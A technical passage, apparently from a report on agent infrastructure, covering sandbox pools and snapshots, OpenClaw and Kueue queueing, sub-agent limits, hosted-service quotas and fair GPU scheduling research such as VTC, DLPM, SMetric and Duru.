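The calculation fails when one event starts many sessions. Suppose an agent splits its task among 50 others and starts them all together. About nine find a ready sandbox, and 41 wait. The 10 sandboxes already in preparation become ready over the next minute, but the last 31 agents wait the full 60 seconds, and other users' sessions wait behind them. The pool would need 68 sandboxes to serve such a burst without delay at the same 99.3% reliability, and about 58 of them would usually be idle.

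Real bursts can be larger. When two of Amazon's training runs started together, they requested 132 sandboxes in one second, compared with an average of 1.8 per second. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues limited a pool to 32 sandboxes and replaced them at a rate of 0.3 per second. About half the requests had to wait for a new sandbox, and the median wait among those was 38.6 seconds.

Preparing workers can take longer during a burst. Yan and colleagues ran two tests, each creating 1,000 sandboxes at 10 a second. In the first, they spread the sandboxes across servers, and the slowest 1% took at least 8 seconds to become ready. In the second, they let Kubernetes place the sandboxes. It put up to 65 on one server, 254 sandboxes failed their first attempt to get a network address, and the slowest 1% took at least 57 seconds to become ready. The researchers ran each test only once, so changes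 in the cluster may account for some of the difference.

Sending requests more slowly can deliver more sandboxes. In a test of 10,000 simultaneous requests, Agent Sandbox's default client produced 1,124 usable sandboxes and left 2,570 running when it exited. All 10,000 succeeded once Amazon's engineers added retries and limited the request rate. Leftover sandboxes are a recurring problem because a caller may give up and try again while the cluster is still building the first sandbox. In one of Amazon's stress tests, live sandboxes outnumbered the places for agents to use them by at least 4,181.

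An operator can also have the pool grow with demand. One Agent Sandbox example adjusts it between 10 and 100 sandboxes as the rate of claims changes. This helps when demand rises gradually, but it can't help much with a burst that arrives within a second if each sandbox takes a minute to prepare. For such bursts, Royal and Hockin propose keeping suspended virtual machines in reserve, which they say can refill the warm pool quickly at a fraction of the cost.

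Amazon found that its pool cut the typical wait for sandboxes that test an agent's finished code from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds, but raised reserved processor time to 2.46 times its previous level. The researchers could not establish that the pool sped up training after the first step, because other work continues during the wait. Amazon now creates sandboxes on demand by default. A six-second delay would matter much more if a person were waiting for the result.

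### Saving and restoring a sandbox

A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's state. Some snapshots contain only files, so the platform has to restart any programs that were running. Others also include memory, so a half-finished test run can continue from the instruction where it stopped.

Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots* explains how the fuller kind works on Google's Kubernetes service. The platform pauses the sandbox and saves its memory, processor state and local files. To restore the sandbox, it creates a new one with a new network address, loads the gVisor kernel in a few seconds and lets the programs resume before all their memory has loaded. If a program needs memory that hasn't loaded yet, gVisor pauses the program and fetches that memory first. Connections to outside services close, so programs have to reconnect. Attached storage volumes are not in the snapshot and need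 their own backups.

The snapshot must also match the new machine's processor family and gVisor version. An upgrade can therefore prevent a saved session from resuming in full, although a snapshot of the files alone has looser requirements.

*DeltaBox* (2026) found that restoring a sandbox is much faster when its memory has been saved. A simple method that copied the files and then repeated the agent's earlier actions took 14.2 seconds. Copying accounted for only 4% of that time, and the rest was spent restarting the agent, reloading its indexes and repeating its work. A self-hosted copy of E2B, which saves memory, restored the sandbox in about 0.4 seconds. However, the agent also had to wait almost 1.1 seconds while E2B took the snapshot.

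One snapshot can also start many sandboxes. An operator prepares a sandbox with the repository and packages in place, saves it as a "golden" snapshot and restores every new sandbox from it. On Agent Substrate, a newer Google project, the first golden snapshot takes about 60 to 90 seconds to prepare, according to kagent's *Agent Substrate*, but later sandboxes skip that work.

### Sharing a few workers among many idle agents

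Suspension helps most when agents spend long periods waiting. Agent Sandbox's own suspend setting stops the container and its programs but keeps the files on its storage volumes. On Google's service, the platform can save the container's memory before stopping it.

Agent Substrate separates the list of sessions from the pool of workers. When a message arrives for a suspended session, the system restores the session's snapshot on any free worker and passes on the message. When the session goes idle, the system saves it again and gives the worker to another session. DZone explains that a paused session's snapshot stays on the server's own disk, while a suspended session's snapshot goes to shared storage, which takes longer to reach but survives the loss of the server.

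In a demonstration, Agent Substrate's developers ran about 250 sessions on eight workers, a ratio of more than 30 to one. That works only while few sessions are active. If each worker runs one session at a time and sessions are active 20% of the time, as Anthropic's figures on waiting suggest, 250 sessions would need about 50 workers on average, a ratio of five to one, and more during busy periods. The gain in Google's test with OpenClaw was also smaller. *Google Cloud boosts AI agent density with GKE sandbox* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the number of agents on one large server could more than triple. The Stack's *With Agent Substrate, Google chases a Kubernetes moment for AI agents* quotes Agent Substrate's developers describing the project as "in VERY early development".

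Suspending a sandbox too often can cost more than leaving it on. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) collected processor and memory use from over 100 sandboxes and applied the billing model of Amazon's Lambda MicroVMs. Suspending the sandbox after every tool call cut the cost of running it by 65%, but the charges for saving and restoring it raised the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on.

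There may be too little time to suspend a session during a model call, because saving and restoring take about 1.5 seconds in total by E2B's figures, and a model's reply often takes only a few seconds. A wait for a person is a better time to suspend, because it may last hours. The harness can distinguish the two kinds of wait, but a monitor that measures only processor use may misclassify a long model call as an abandoned session. If the platform suspends sessions that look abandoned instead of deleting them, a mistake causes only a short delay.

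### Creating a sandbox only when the agent needs one

In the first version of Managed Agents, every session had to wait for a container and a copy of the repository, even if it never ran any code. Anthropic's engineers later moved the harness out of the container, and it now requests a container only when the model first uses a tool that needs one.

That change cut the median time to first token, the wait for the first piece of output, by roughly 60%. The 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%. The larger drop for the slowest sessions suggests that container setup had accounted for most of the longest waits, perhaps because some repositories were very large.

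These figures leave out the wait for the first tool. If a programmer asks the agent to run a test suite, the first sentence of the reply may appear quickly, but the tests can't start until the container is ready. A warm pool can shorten that wait, and the pool can also be smaller because sessions that only need text no longer take a sandbox from it. OpenClaw can't get the same benefit when its harness runs on the worker, because the first model call then has to wait for the worker.

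### What a reused sandbox can carry over

Reusing a sandbox avoids repeating the setup, but files, packages or running programs from the previous session may remain. A leftover program can read credentials that arrive later, as on OpenClaw's workers. Git's cleanup commands restore a repository but don't undo other changes, such as packages installed elsewhere on the system.

Amazon's service can use the same sandbox up to eight times to test finished code. When it creates a sandbox, it records the repository, installed packages, system and home directories, environment settings and running processes. After each use, it either restores that state or deletes the sandbox. On one set of coding tasks, only 8 of 64,199 checks required a new sandbox. On another, 23.7% did, often because the tests had rebuilt files. The service can't detect changes to anything it didn't record, and Yan and colleagues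 don't claim that it protects against a malicious user on the same servers. This kind of reuse suits a company's own test jobs better than it suits sandboxes that pass between customers.

Snapshots can copy secrets as well as files, and they can copy the stored state that a program's random-number generator uses to compute each number. If the platform restores two sandboxes from one snapshot, both may generate the same random numbers and the same encryption key, so a session in one sandbox could work out the other's key. Google Cloud tells developers to reset random seeds and identifiers after a restore and to replace keys and certificates created before the snapshot. A restored program may also keep using old environment variables until it reads the new ones.

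A golden snapshot is safest when the operator takes it before any user's data or credentials reach the sandbox. Operators can also restrict which sandboxes can restore snapshots of sessions in progress. Google Cloud can match snapshots to sandboxes by tenant label, so that one customer's sandbox never starts from another's snapshot. Agent Sandbox's *Snapshots* recommends a narrower rule that lets a sandbox restore only its own snapshots.

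The platform can limit reuse of a running machine to the same user and recheck its software before each session. This protects users from one another, but a file or program left over from one project can still affect the same user's next project. Confidential projects therefore need a new sandbox even when the user is the same.

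## Queues: which session runs next

A session with a ready sandbox may still have to wait to start its next turn, either because it is busy with an earlier message or because the platform is already running as many turns as it can support. A queue handles both cases by running only one turn at a time for each session and limiting how many turns run across all sessions.

The one-turn rule keeps a session's history and files consistent. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to rename a function and, a minute later, to write a test for it. If both turns ran at once, the second could read the file before the rename and write a test that calls the old name. Both turns would also add messages to the same history, so their tool results might get mixed together. Sessions with separate files and histories avoid these problems and can run in parallel, up to the platform's limit.

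### First the session, then the lane

OpenClaw's *Command queue*, documentation from November 2026, describes a queue with two stages. A turn first waits until its session is free, then waits for a place in a **lane**, a queue with its own limit on how many runs can be active at once.

If a turn took its place in the lane before the session stage, eight messages to one busy session could fill eight places while only one did any work. The session stage also comes before the choice of harness, so a user who switches a session from OpenClaw's harness to Codex can't start a second turn while the first is running. The same rule applies to moving a session. OpenClaw's *Dispatching a cloud session* says that a request to move a session to a cloud worker during an active turn returns a busy error, and the user has to try again later. In Managed Agents, too, the harness handles a session's events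 in order, and an empty `processed_at` field marks an event that is still waiting, according to Anthropic's *Session event stream*.

OpenClaw's lanes have these default limits:

| Work | Who shares the places | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Turns started by incoming messages (the main lane) | All sessions on the gateway | 8, or four times the available CPU parallelism if that is larger |
| Ordinary sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts | The sub-agents of one session | 8 |
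| Swarm sub-agents, which a script starts in large groups | One group | 32 |
| Background jobs from plugins | All plugins on the gateway | 8 |

A gateway that can run four threads at once has 16 places in its main lane, probably because it spends much of each turn waiting for the model. Scheduled jobs have separate lanes, so a slow nightly job doesn't take a place from someone waiting for a reply.

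The queue controls only the order in which turns start. OpenClaw Lab's *Lanes + Queues (Implementation)*, an independent reading of an older version of the source code, notes that turns may finish in a different order. It also explains that the warning OpenClaw logs after a two-second wait doesn't cancel anything.

### Priority that runs out

Within a lane, OpenClaw lets a foreground job start before normal jobs that joined the queue up to 15 seconds earlier and background jobs that joined up to 30 seconds earlier. Jobs that joined earlier than that start before the foreground job.

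A background job that arrives at second 0 therefore counts as if it had arrived at second 30. A foreground job that arrives at second 20 passes it, but one that arrives at second 31 doesn't.

That time limit prevents starvation, where a steady stream of foreground jobs could keep a background job waiting forever. Only foreground jobs that arrive in the next 30 seconds can go ahead of the background job, which is about 60 jobs at two arrivals a second. The background job may still wait a long time for those 60 to start, but the line ahead of it stops growing after the 30 seconds.

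The priority rule affects only waiting turns; OpenClaw never stops a running turn to make room for a more urgent one (preemption). With 16 places and turns that last 30 seconds, a place becomes free about every two seconds, so a person rarely notices the wait. If turns average two hours, a place becomes free only about every seven and a half minutes, and if all 16 started together, the next message could wait nearly two hours.

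The time limit makes this worse for people when turns are long. Suppose ten background jobs have waited in the same lane for a minute when a person sends a message. The message can't overtake them because they have waited too long, so if one place frees up every seven and a half minutes, the person waits about 80 minutes. An operator who expects long turns would do better to give those turns a separate lane or raise the main lane's limit than to rely on priority.

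OpenClaw has a watchdog that cancels turns that stop making progress. The session's next turn still has to wait for the cancelled one to finish cleaning up, because the old turn may still be writing after a timeout. The watchdog doesn't shorten the wait behind a long turn that is working normally, and a turn waiting for a person's approval may also hold its place.

### Messages that arrive during a turn

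People often write to an agent while it is working, perhaps to correct it. OpenClaw has four settings for such messages:

- **Steer**, the default, passes the message to the running turn. The model sees it after the current tools finish and before it decides what to do next.
- **Follow up** saves each message for a later turn.
- **Collect** also waits, but combines compatible messages into one later turn. Messages from Discord and Telegram still get separate turns.
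- **Interrupt** stops the running turn and starts a new one with the newest message.

Steering can be slow. If the agent has just started a 40-minute test run, a message such as "leave the database alone" won't reach the model until the tests end, unless the user interrupts the tool. If the model requested several tools in sequence, OpenClaw can skip those that haven't started, but it doesn't skip tools in a parallel batch. Interrupt is faster, but the interrupted turn doesn't resume and may leave files half edited.

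Each OpenClaw session can hold 20 waiting messages. By default, when the queue is full, OpenClaw drops the oldest messages but keeps short summaries of them, which it later gives to the agent as a prompt. An operator can instead drop the oldest messages without summaries, which could lose the original request, or refuse the newest, which could lose a correction. Summaries reduce both risks, but a short summary might leave out a condition that mattered. Before applying any of these rules, OpenClaw removes optional background events, such as chatter in a shared room, so they can't push out a user's request.

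A message that waits for its own turn keeps its sender's identity. When the turn starts, the gateway applies the sender's current permissions, so a permission that an administrator removed during the wait no longer applies. Collect combines only messages with compatible permissions.

Steering is riskier because the message joins a turn that already has permissions. If Alice's turn can deploy software to customers and Bob's can't, Bob can still influence what Alice's turn deploys by writing in the same conversation. OpenClaw acknowledges this and allows it by default among people admitted to the conversation. An administrator can turn it off, and Bob's message then waits for a separate turn with his own permissions. That seems safer whenever members of a conversation have different permissions.

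Waiting messages can also remain after the gateway process stops. When a user sends a message to an existing session through the gateway's own apps, the gateway saves it before confirming receipt. After a planned restart, the gateway resumes the interrupted turn and then runs the saved messages in order. After a crash, the saved messages stay in the record but don't run, so the user has to notice and send them again.

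### Dividing a cluster among teams

OpenClaw's main lane has one limit shared by all users, so one person who starts turns in 16 sessions can fill a 16-place lane. That hardly matters on a personal gateway, but a company with several teams usually wants to guarantee each team a share. Kueue, a queueing system for Kubernetes, does this by setting quotas for processors, memory and other resources.

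Kueue's *Cluster Queue* gives an example in which team A has a quota of 9 CPUs and team B has 12. If the administrator puts both teams in one group, either can borrow what the other isn't using, so team A can use all 21 CPUs while team B is idle. When team B has work waiting, Kueue starts it before any new work that would put team A over its quota. If the administrator limits team A's borrowing to one CPU, team A can use at most 10.

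Even if team B's work is next in the queue, it may have to wait while team A's jobs occupy the borrowed CPUs. Kueue can preempt team A's jobs, but doesn't by default. According to Kueue's *Preemption*, it first stops jobs from teams that are over their quotas, then those with the lowest priority, then those that started most recently. Stopping recent jobs tends to waste less work.

Preemption could cause a loop in which two jobs keep evicting each other. Kueue's *Fair Sharing* proves that this can't happen between two teams in a simple group. Each team has a share, a number that measures how much it borrows. Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be team A's share without and with its job, and $B_0$ and $B_1$ the same for team B. If both jobs need borrowed resources and each job raises its team's share, then $A_0 < A_1$ and $B_0 < B_1$. Team A's job may evict team B's only if $A_1 \le B_0$ or $A_1 < B_1$. Since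 $B_0 < B_1$, either condition implies $A_1 < B_1$. By the same reasoning, team B's job could evict team A's in return only if $B_1 < A_1$, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't rule out longer cycles when groups contain other groups.

Kueue also needs a rule for when the oldest job is too large for the free resources. Under its strict rule, smaller jobs wait behind the large one, which wastes the free resources. Under its default rule, smaller jobs can start, but a steady supply of them could delay the large job for a long time. OpenClaw doesn't need such a rule because each turn takes exactly one place.

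Kueue is designed for jobs that run to completion, while an agent's sandbox may stay open for days. Agent Sandbox therefore uses Kueue only to decide when a sandbox starts. In the project's example, the quota is 1 CPU and 1 GiB of memory, and each sandbox requests a tenth of a CPU and 200 MiB. Memory runs out first, so five sandboxes fit. A sixth has to wait even if all five agents are idle, because open sandboxes keep their quota.

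If agents spend 80% of their time waiting for people, as Anthropic's figures suggest, most of a team's quota could go to idle sessions. In OpenClaw, an idle session takes no place in a lane. A Kubernetes operator could do something similar by suspending idle sandboxes, which should release their quotas. Preemption also disrupts an agent more than it does many batch jobs, because an evicted sandbox loses its running programs and anything they held in memory unless the platform saves a snapshot first.

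### Limits at a hosted service

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs agents for other companies on a service called AgentCore. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists a default limit of 5,000 active sessions per account in two of its American regions and 2,500 elsewhere. An account can start 25 new sessions a second. Customers can ask AWS to raise both limits.

An account limited to 5,000 concurrent sessions can keep starting 25 a second only if sessions last less than 200 seconds on average. By default, AWS closes a session's environment after 15 minutes without activity. If each session answers one short request and then sits idle until that timeout, the account can sustain only about 5.6 new sessions a second. A customer can raise that number by closing each session as soon as its work is done.

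A small programming mistake can lower the rate of new sessions much further. AWS regularly checks whether each agent is busy and when that status last changed. *Troubleshoot AgentCore Runtime* describes agents that always give the current time as the time of the last change, so their idle period never reaches 15 minutes and their sessions stay open until the eight-hour maximum. At that length, a limit of 5,000 simultaneous sessions allows only about 10 new ones a minute. When a burst of requests takes the account to its limit, AWS returns an error, so a customer who wants a request to wait has to retry it or keep a separate queue.

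When Claude has no free capacity for a session that a user requests in a chat thread, Anthropic queues the request and normally starts it within a few minutes. Jules, Google's coding agent, has both a concurrent and a daily task limit, according to Google's *Limits and Plans*. The largest plan allows 60 tasks at once and 300 a day. A user can keep all 60 places busy all day only if the tasks average at least 4.8 hours. For shorter tasks, the daily limit restricts the total, and the concurrent limit mainly restricts bursts.

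### Agents that start other agents

An agent can start other agents much faster than a person can type requests, and those agents can start more. If they all share one queue, they can deadlock. Suppose the queue allows eight agents to run at once, and all eight are waiting for sub-agents in the same queue. No sub-agent can start, so no agent can finish.

OpenClaw avoids this by putting sub-agents in a lane that belongs to the session that started them, so they don't compete with their parent for a place. Kueue doesn't provide this protection by itself, because it treats each sandbox as an independent job (described in Kueue's *Run A Sandbox*). If five agents filled the five-sandbox quota above and each waited for a sub-agent in a new sandbox, all five could wait indefinitely.

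The separate lanes also keep one session's sub-agents from delaying another's. In September 2026, OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* described the limit of eight running sub-agents as global. By November, OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* applied the limit to each session that spawns sub-agents, and warned that these limits don't cap the total number running on the gateway.

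Two other limits control how far the agents can multiply. A session can have five active sub-agents by default, so it normally reaches that limit before it can use all eight places. Sub-agents can start their own sub-agents down to a depth of five levels. If every agent above the last level had five active sub-agents, one session could have

$$5 + 5^2 + 5^3 + 5^4 + 5^5 = 3{,}905$$

of them at once. Under the old global limit, only eight would have run at a time. Now the documented limits would let all 3,905 run, although the gateway's memory or the model provider's rate limits would probably stop them much earlier. Reducing the depth has the largest effect. At two levels, the maximum is 30.

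For larger groups, OpenClaw's *Swarm* sets separate limits. A group can have up to 32 sub-agents running and 50 live, including those waiting to run. If a script requests 60 at once, 32 run, 18 wait in order, and OpenClaw rejects the other 10 with an error that names the limit. The script can start more as earlier ones finish, but the group can start only 200 over its lifetime. This last limit stops a script that keeps starting new agents without reaching a stopping point. A limit on live agents alone wouldn't stop it, since each finished agent makes room for another.

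Runaway spawning is more expensive with cloud workers. Under OpenClaw's July plan, a session on a worker couldn't start more workers. According to the later documentation on dispatching cloud sessions, an agent on a worker can start a child session, and the gateway leases another machine for it. The parent's turn stays active while the gateway prepares that machine. The limits on sub-agents presumably apply too, but an operator who pays for each machine may want much lower ones.

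Sub-agents that OpenClaw has accepted keep running if their parent finishes normally or times out. When a user explicitly stops the parent, OpenClaw also cancels its sub-agents and their descendants, including those still in the queue. If a launch fails and OpenClaw can't confirm that the new sub-agent has stopped, it keeps counting that sub-agent against the session's limit, so the session can't replace an agent that may still be running.

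## Sharing model capacity fairly among agents

A turn that has a place in its lane still shares the model with every other active session, and model capacity often runs short before anything else. Sandboxes sit idle most of the time, but each model call needs time on a GPU, the expensive processor that runs language models.

A busy model also delays an agent more than it delays a person asking a single question. Each of the agent's calls depends on the result of the one before, so the harness can't send them all at once. If every call waits an extra three seconds, the person's question takes three seconds longer to answer, and an agent turn with 40 calls takes two minutes longer. A scheduler that handles each call separately doesn't track how long the agent has already waited.

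### Why an agent should return to the same server

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens. For each token in a prompt, it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, which it needs again for every later token. The server keeps them in GPU memory, in the **KV cache**. A prompt cache reuses these results when a later prompt begins with the same text.

Agents benefit from this because the harness sends the whole history with every call. Suppose a session has a history of 50,000 tokens and a tool adds 1,000 more. A server that still has the history cached processes only the 1,000 new tokens, while any other server processes all 51,000.

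*SMETRIC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this reuse at Bailian, Alibaba's model service. The data covers two hours of peak traffic on 29 May 2026 from two clusters that serve only coding agents. With unlimited storage, the servers could have reused more than 80% of the prompt tokens, compared with 54–62% in ordinary chat. About two-thirds of the reuse came from earlier calls in the same session, and another 18–20% from standard instructions that many sessions share. Around 90% of the reuse happened within 100 seconds.

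At these levels, small changes in reuse have a large effect. If reuse rises from 70% to 80%, the share of tokens left to process falls from 30% to 20%, which is a third less work.

The cache takes up a lot of memory, though. On one popular model, a 128,000-token prompt needs about 32 GB. Three such sessions would fill one of the 96 GB GPUs that Wang and colleagues used in their tests, leaving no room for the model. A provider that always sends sessions back to the server that holds their cache may also overload that server while others are idle.

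### Equal shares per agent or per user

Suppose one user runs 20 agents and another runs one, all equally busy. If every agent gets an equal share of the model, the first user gets 20/21 of the capacity, or about 95%. If every user gets an equal share, each gets 50%, and the second user's only agent runs 20 times as fast as any of the first user's.

Capacity can be divided equally among users or among agents, and the better choice depends on who the users are. Equal shares per user seem right if one person has started 20 attempts at the same problem. If the "user" is a company account shared by 20 employees, equal shares per agent may be fairer.

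The provider also has to decide how to measure usage. Many providers limit the number of requests per minute, but one request may contain 200 tokens and another 50,000, so a user with long prompts can take far more of the model's time than one who sends the same number of short requests.

### The Virtual Token Counter

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, proposed sharing capacity by tokens instead. Their scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), keeps a running total for each client and always starts the next waiting request from the client with the lowest total. For a request with $n_p$ prompt tokens and $n_q$ output tokens, client $i$'s counter rises by

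$$c_i \leftarrow c_i + w_p n_p + w_q n_q$$

The researchers weight each prompt token at $w_p = 1$ and each output token at $w_q = 2$. Output tokens have the higher weight because the model produces them one at a time, while it can process a prompt's tokens in parallel. The scheduler adds the prompt's weighted tokens when a request starts and each output token's weight as it appears, so it doesn't need the reply's length in advance.

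Suppose client A sends prompts of 1,000 tokens, client B sends prompts of 200, and every reply has 100 tokens. Each of A's requests costs 1,000 + 2 × 100 = 1,200, and each of B's costs 200 + 2 × 100 = 400. If the server handles one request at a time and A wins ties, the counters change like this:

| Requests served | A's counter | B's counter |
|---|---|---|
| One from A | 1,200 | 0 |
| Three from B | 1,200 | 1,200 |
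| One from A | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| One from B | 2,400 | 1,600 |

B runs three requests for every one of A's, and both receive the same amount of service over time. If client C arrives with a counter of 0 and requests that add 400 each to it, C could run four in a row while A and B waited. VTC prevents this by raising C's counter to 1,600, the lowest total among the clients already waiting. A client therefore can't save up unused capacity for later, and the other clients get that capacity immediately.

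Real servers process many requests together, so the totals can drift apart while replies are still growing. Sheng and colleagues proved that for two clients who always have requests waiting, the difference in service never exceeds

$$2\max(w_p L,\; w_q M)$$

where $L$ is the longest allowed prompt and $M$ is the number of tokens that fit in the server's memory at once. Their main test server held 10,000 tokens, which gives a limit of 40,000 weighted tokens, no matter how long the two clients compete. They also proved that no scheduler can guarantee a difference below half that limit if it keeps memory full and never interrupts a request.

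They then replayed ten minutes of real chatbot traffic, divided among 27 clients, on one GPU. VTC processed 779 tokens a second, about the same as serving requests in order of arrival. Limiting each client to five requests a minute instead reduced throughput to 340. The average gap in service between clients was smaller under that limit (84, against 252 for VTC), but only because it rejected many requests the server had room for. Raising the limit to 30 requests a minute increased throughput to 747 but widened the gap to 309.

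### Fairness without losing the cache

VTC counts the whole prompt against a client even when most of it is cached. In the earlier example of a 50,000-token history with 1,000 new tokens, a 200-token reply would add 51,400 to the agent's count. VTC also switches between clients often, and each switch may push out cached text that the previous client was about to use again.

A scheduler could instead serve the requests with the most cached text first. That is efficient, but a client that sends a stream of prompts with the same long opening could then keep everyone else waiting. Deficit Longest Prefix Match (DLPM), which Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving*, designed, limits this by giving each client an allowance:

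1. The server sorts the waiting requests by how much of each prompt is in its cache.
2. It starts requests from the top of the list but skips any client that has used up its allowance.
3. It deducts the new prompt tokens and the output tokens from the client's allowance. Cached tokens are free.
4. When every client with waiting requests has run out, the server adds the same amount, $Q$, to each allowance that has run out.

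The 51,400-token call now counts as 1,400 tokens. If other clients' work pushes the session out of the cache, the next call counts in full again, so an agent's counted usage depends partly on how busy the other clients are.

A larger $Q$ lets the server stay with one client for longer, which saves more work but raises the limit on how much two clients' service can differ. In tests on up to eight GPUs, in which one client sent too many requests or unusually long prompts, a version of DLPM for several servers processed up to 2.87 times as much as VTC. It was slightly less fair than VTC, but well-behaved clients' latency was almost three times as high on average under VTC, because the server spent so much time recomputing lost caches.

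Fairness reduced throughput in one test. The clients asked questions about long documents, with an average of 21,449 reusable tokens per prompt and 15 tokens per answer. When one client sent documents twice as long as the others', Preble, a scheduler that doesn't guarantee fairness, had higher throughput on eight GPUs than the fair scheduler DLPM. Almost all the work was reading documents, so DLPM lost a lot of work each time it gave up a cached document to serve another client.

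### Routing whole sessions with SMetric

A large provider runs many model servers, each with a full copy of the model, and has to choose one for every call. It could keep each session on one server if it knew which calls belonged together. But the usual programming interfaces don't require a session identifier, and some of Bailian's business customers send their traffic through proxies that hide where it came from.

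SMetric, the scheduler that Wang and colleagues built, uses the prompt to determine whether a call starts a new session. If the prompt contains no earlier exchange, SMetric treats the call as a new session and sends it to the least busy server. Otherwise, it looks for the server with the most matching text in its cache, which is probably the one that handled the previous call. SMetric can misclassify a continuing session as new when a harness summarises its history, but little of the old cache matches the summarised prompt anyway, so this loses little cache reuse.

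Always sending a session back to the same server can overload that server. In the Bailian traffic, a quarter of the sessions used more than 80% of the tokens, and no one can tell at the first call which sessions will grow, so several large ones may end up on the same server. SMetric therefore estimates whether the session's current server can begin its reply before a deadline. If it can't, SMetric moves the session to the least busy server, which copies the cached results from a shared store in ordinary memory. If no server can meet the deadline, the session stays where it is, because moving it would only add work.

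The researchers replayed a sample of the traffic on 32 GPUs. They compared SMetric with Bailian's production scheduler, simple load balancing and several other schedulers, including LMetric, Preble and two versions of the open-source llm-d. They counted output tokens only from calls that met two deadlines. With the smaller model, the first token had to arrive within one second plus 62.5 milliseconds per 1,000 prompt tokens, and later tokens could take at most 20 milliseconds each.

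| Test | SMetric | Best alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-billion-parameter model, 32 servers | 1,860 tokens/s | 1,708 (LMetric) | 9% |
| 235-billion-parameter model, 8 servers | 399 tokens/s | 346 (LMetric) | 15% |
| Prompt processing only, 32 servers | 245,000 tokens/s | 226,000 (Dynamo) | 9% |

These are each scheduler's peak results. On the smaller model, the gain was under 1% at moderate load but reached 26% once demand exceeded the cluster's capacity. SMetric was also 10% ahead on a public record of Codex sessions, which averaged 33 model calls each, compared with 2.3 in the Bailian sample.

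SMetric's advantage depends on the shared store. Without one, it no longer led, and with a small one, it fell 2% behind two other schedulers in the prompt-processing test. The test cluster was also tiny compared with the original clusters, which have thousands of processors.

SMetric balances work among servers rather than users, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure fairness. A user with 20 sessions would still get about 20 times the capacity of a user with one. A provider could combine session routing with a fair queue on each server, much as the multi-server version of DLPM does.

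### How far each agent has fallen behind

Token counts don't show whether an agent is making reasonable progress on its task. SAGA, a scheduler by Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), bases its decisions on the whole workflow instead. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* that SAGA uses deadlines and predictions of how much work remains. They doubt that these predictions can be accurate, because an agent may fail a test and have to try again.

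Their own scheduler, Duru, looks only at what has already happened. It starts from an agent's slowdown,

$$S = \frac{T_{\text{shared}} + T_{\text{queue}}}{T_{\text{alone}}}$$

where $T_{\text{shared}}$ is the time the model spends on the agent's calls while also serving others, $T_{\text{queue}}$ is the time those calls wait, and $T_{\text{alone}}$ is the time they would take on an otherwise idle server. Time spent running tools doesn't count. Duru estimates $T_{\text{alone}}$ from speed measurements made in advance. In validation tests, the average error was below 2%.

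A 60-second wait makes a 10-second job take 7 times as long, but a 10-minute job only 1.1 times as long. Queueing therefore slows short jobs proportionally more, and checking that agents received equal numbers of tokens would not reveal this.

Slowdown also rises when the whole system is busy, even if every agent gets a fair share. Duru corrects for this by multiplying the slowdown by the share of a server the agent was entitled to. If four agents constantly share one server, each is entitled to a quarter of it. An agent that needs 60 seconds alone but takes 240 has a slowdown of 4 and a normalised slowdown of 4 × ¼ = 1, which is exactly fair. If it takes 480 seconds, its normalised slowdown is 2. Duru adjusts the entitlement whenever the number of active agents changes.

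Lee and colleagues used this measure to show that efficient scheduling can hurt some agents. A scheduler called Continuum keeps an agent's cache in GPU memory while the agent runs a tool. On records of Claude Code and Codex sessions, it processed up to 3.5 times as much as a server that took requests in order of arrival. But as the number of agents grew, the 99th percentile of normalised slowdown rose from 3.5 to 25.5 (only the worst-off 1% exceed this level). Cached sessions ran quickly while others waited for memory.

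Duru prioritises the agents that have fallen furthest behind, both when it admits them to a server and when the server picks its next call. If there isn't enough memory for a waiting agent whose normalised slowdown has reached 1, Duru admits it anyway and pauses others that are running tools. Setting that threshold too low can slow everything down, because agents keep pushing each other out of the cache.

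The researchers tested Duru with three models, three sets of recorded agent sessions and GPUs from both NVIDIA and AMD. The agents needed roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times as much cache memory as the GPUs had. They compared Duru with three ways of assigning calls to servers, including one based on VTC, and three ways of ordering calls on each server.

Across 15 combinations of model, sessions and hardware, Duru cut the 99th percentile of normalised slowdown by an average of 44.4% compared with the main baseline, NVIDIA's Dynamo with a scheduler called ThunderAgent. Throughput ranged from 91.8% to 127.4% of the baseline's, so Duru lost 8.2% in the worst case but was both fairer and faster in others. Fairness got worse in one combination, which ran GitHub Copilot sessions on NVIDIA GPUs. Those sessions had many long new prompts that slowed other agents' replies on the same server, and reordering the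 queue couldn't prevent that.

In a simulation of 48 hours of Copilot traffic, Duru finished 97.4% of tasks within five times their standalone time, using an average of 76 GPUs. Dynamo finished 93.4% with 89 GPUs. In simulations of larger clusters, fairness can get worse as a provider adds servers, even with the same number of agents per GPU. Agents tend to stay with the server that has their cache, and with more servers, at least one is more likely to be overloaded.

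Duru schedules by almost the same measure used to score it, and most of the alternatives were designed for speed, so its lead on that measure isn't surprising. The more useful result is that the improvement usually came with little loss of throughput. Duru also needs data showing which agent made each call. A company that runs its own agents and models can supply that data, but a public provider often doesn't have it.

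Duru gives each main agent one share and divides that share among any sub-agents, so an agent can't gain capacity by starting more of them. But a user who runs 20 separate sessions still gets 20 shares. In the earlier example, the first user would get 95% of the capacity with 20 separate sessions and 50% with one session that had 19 sub-agents.

### Staying within a provider's limits

Companies that rent a model can't change the provider's scheduler, but they can control how they send calls. Providers commonly limit an account's requests and tokens per minute, and return an error when the account exceeds a limit. Agents reach token limits quickly because they resend their history with each call. Under a limit of 80,000 tokens a minute, an agent with a 40,000-token history could make only two calls a minute, unless the provider didn't count cached tokens.

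In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) report running 11 Claude Code agents on one account. Three agents failed after connection errors, and each had already used about 45,000 tokens. The researchers believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

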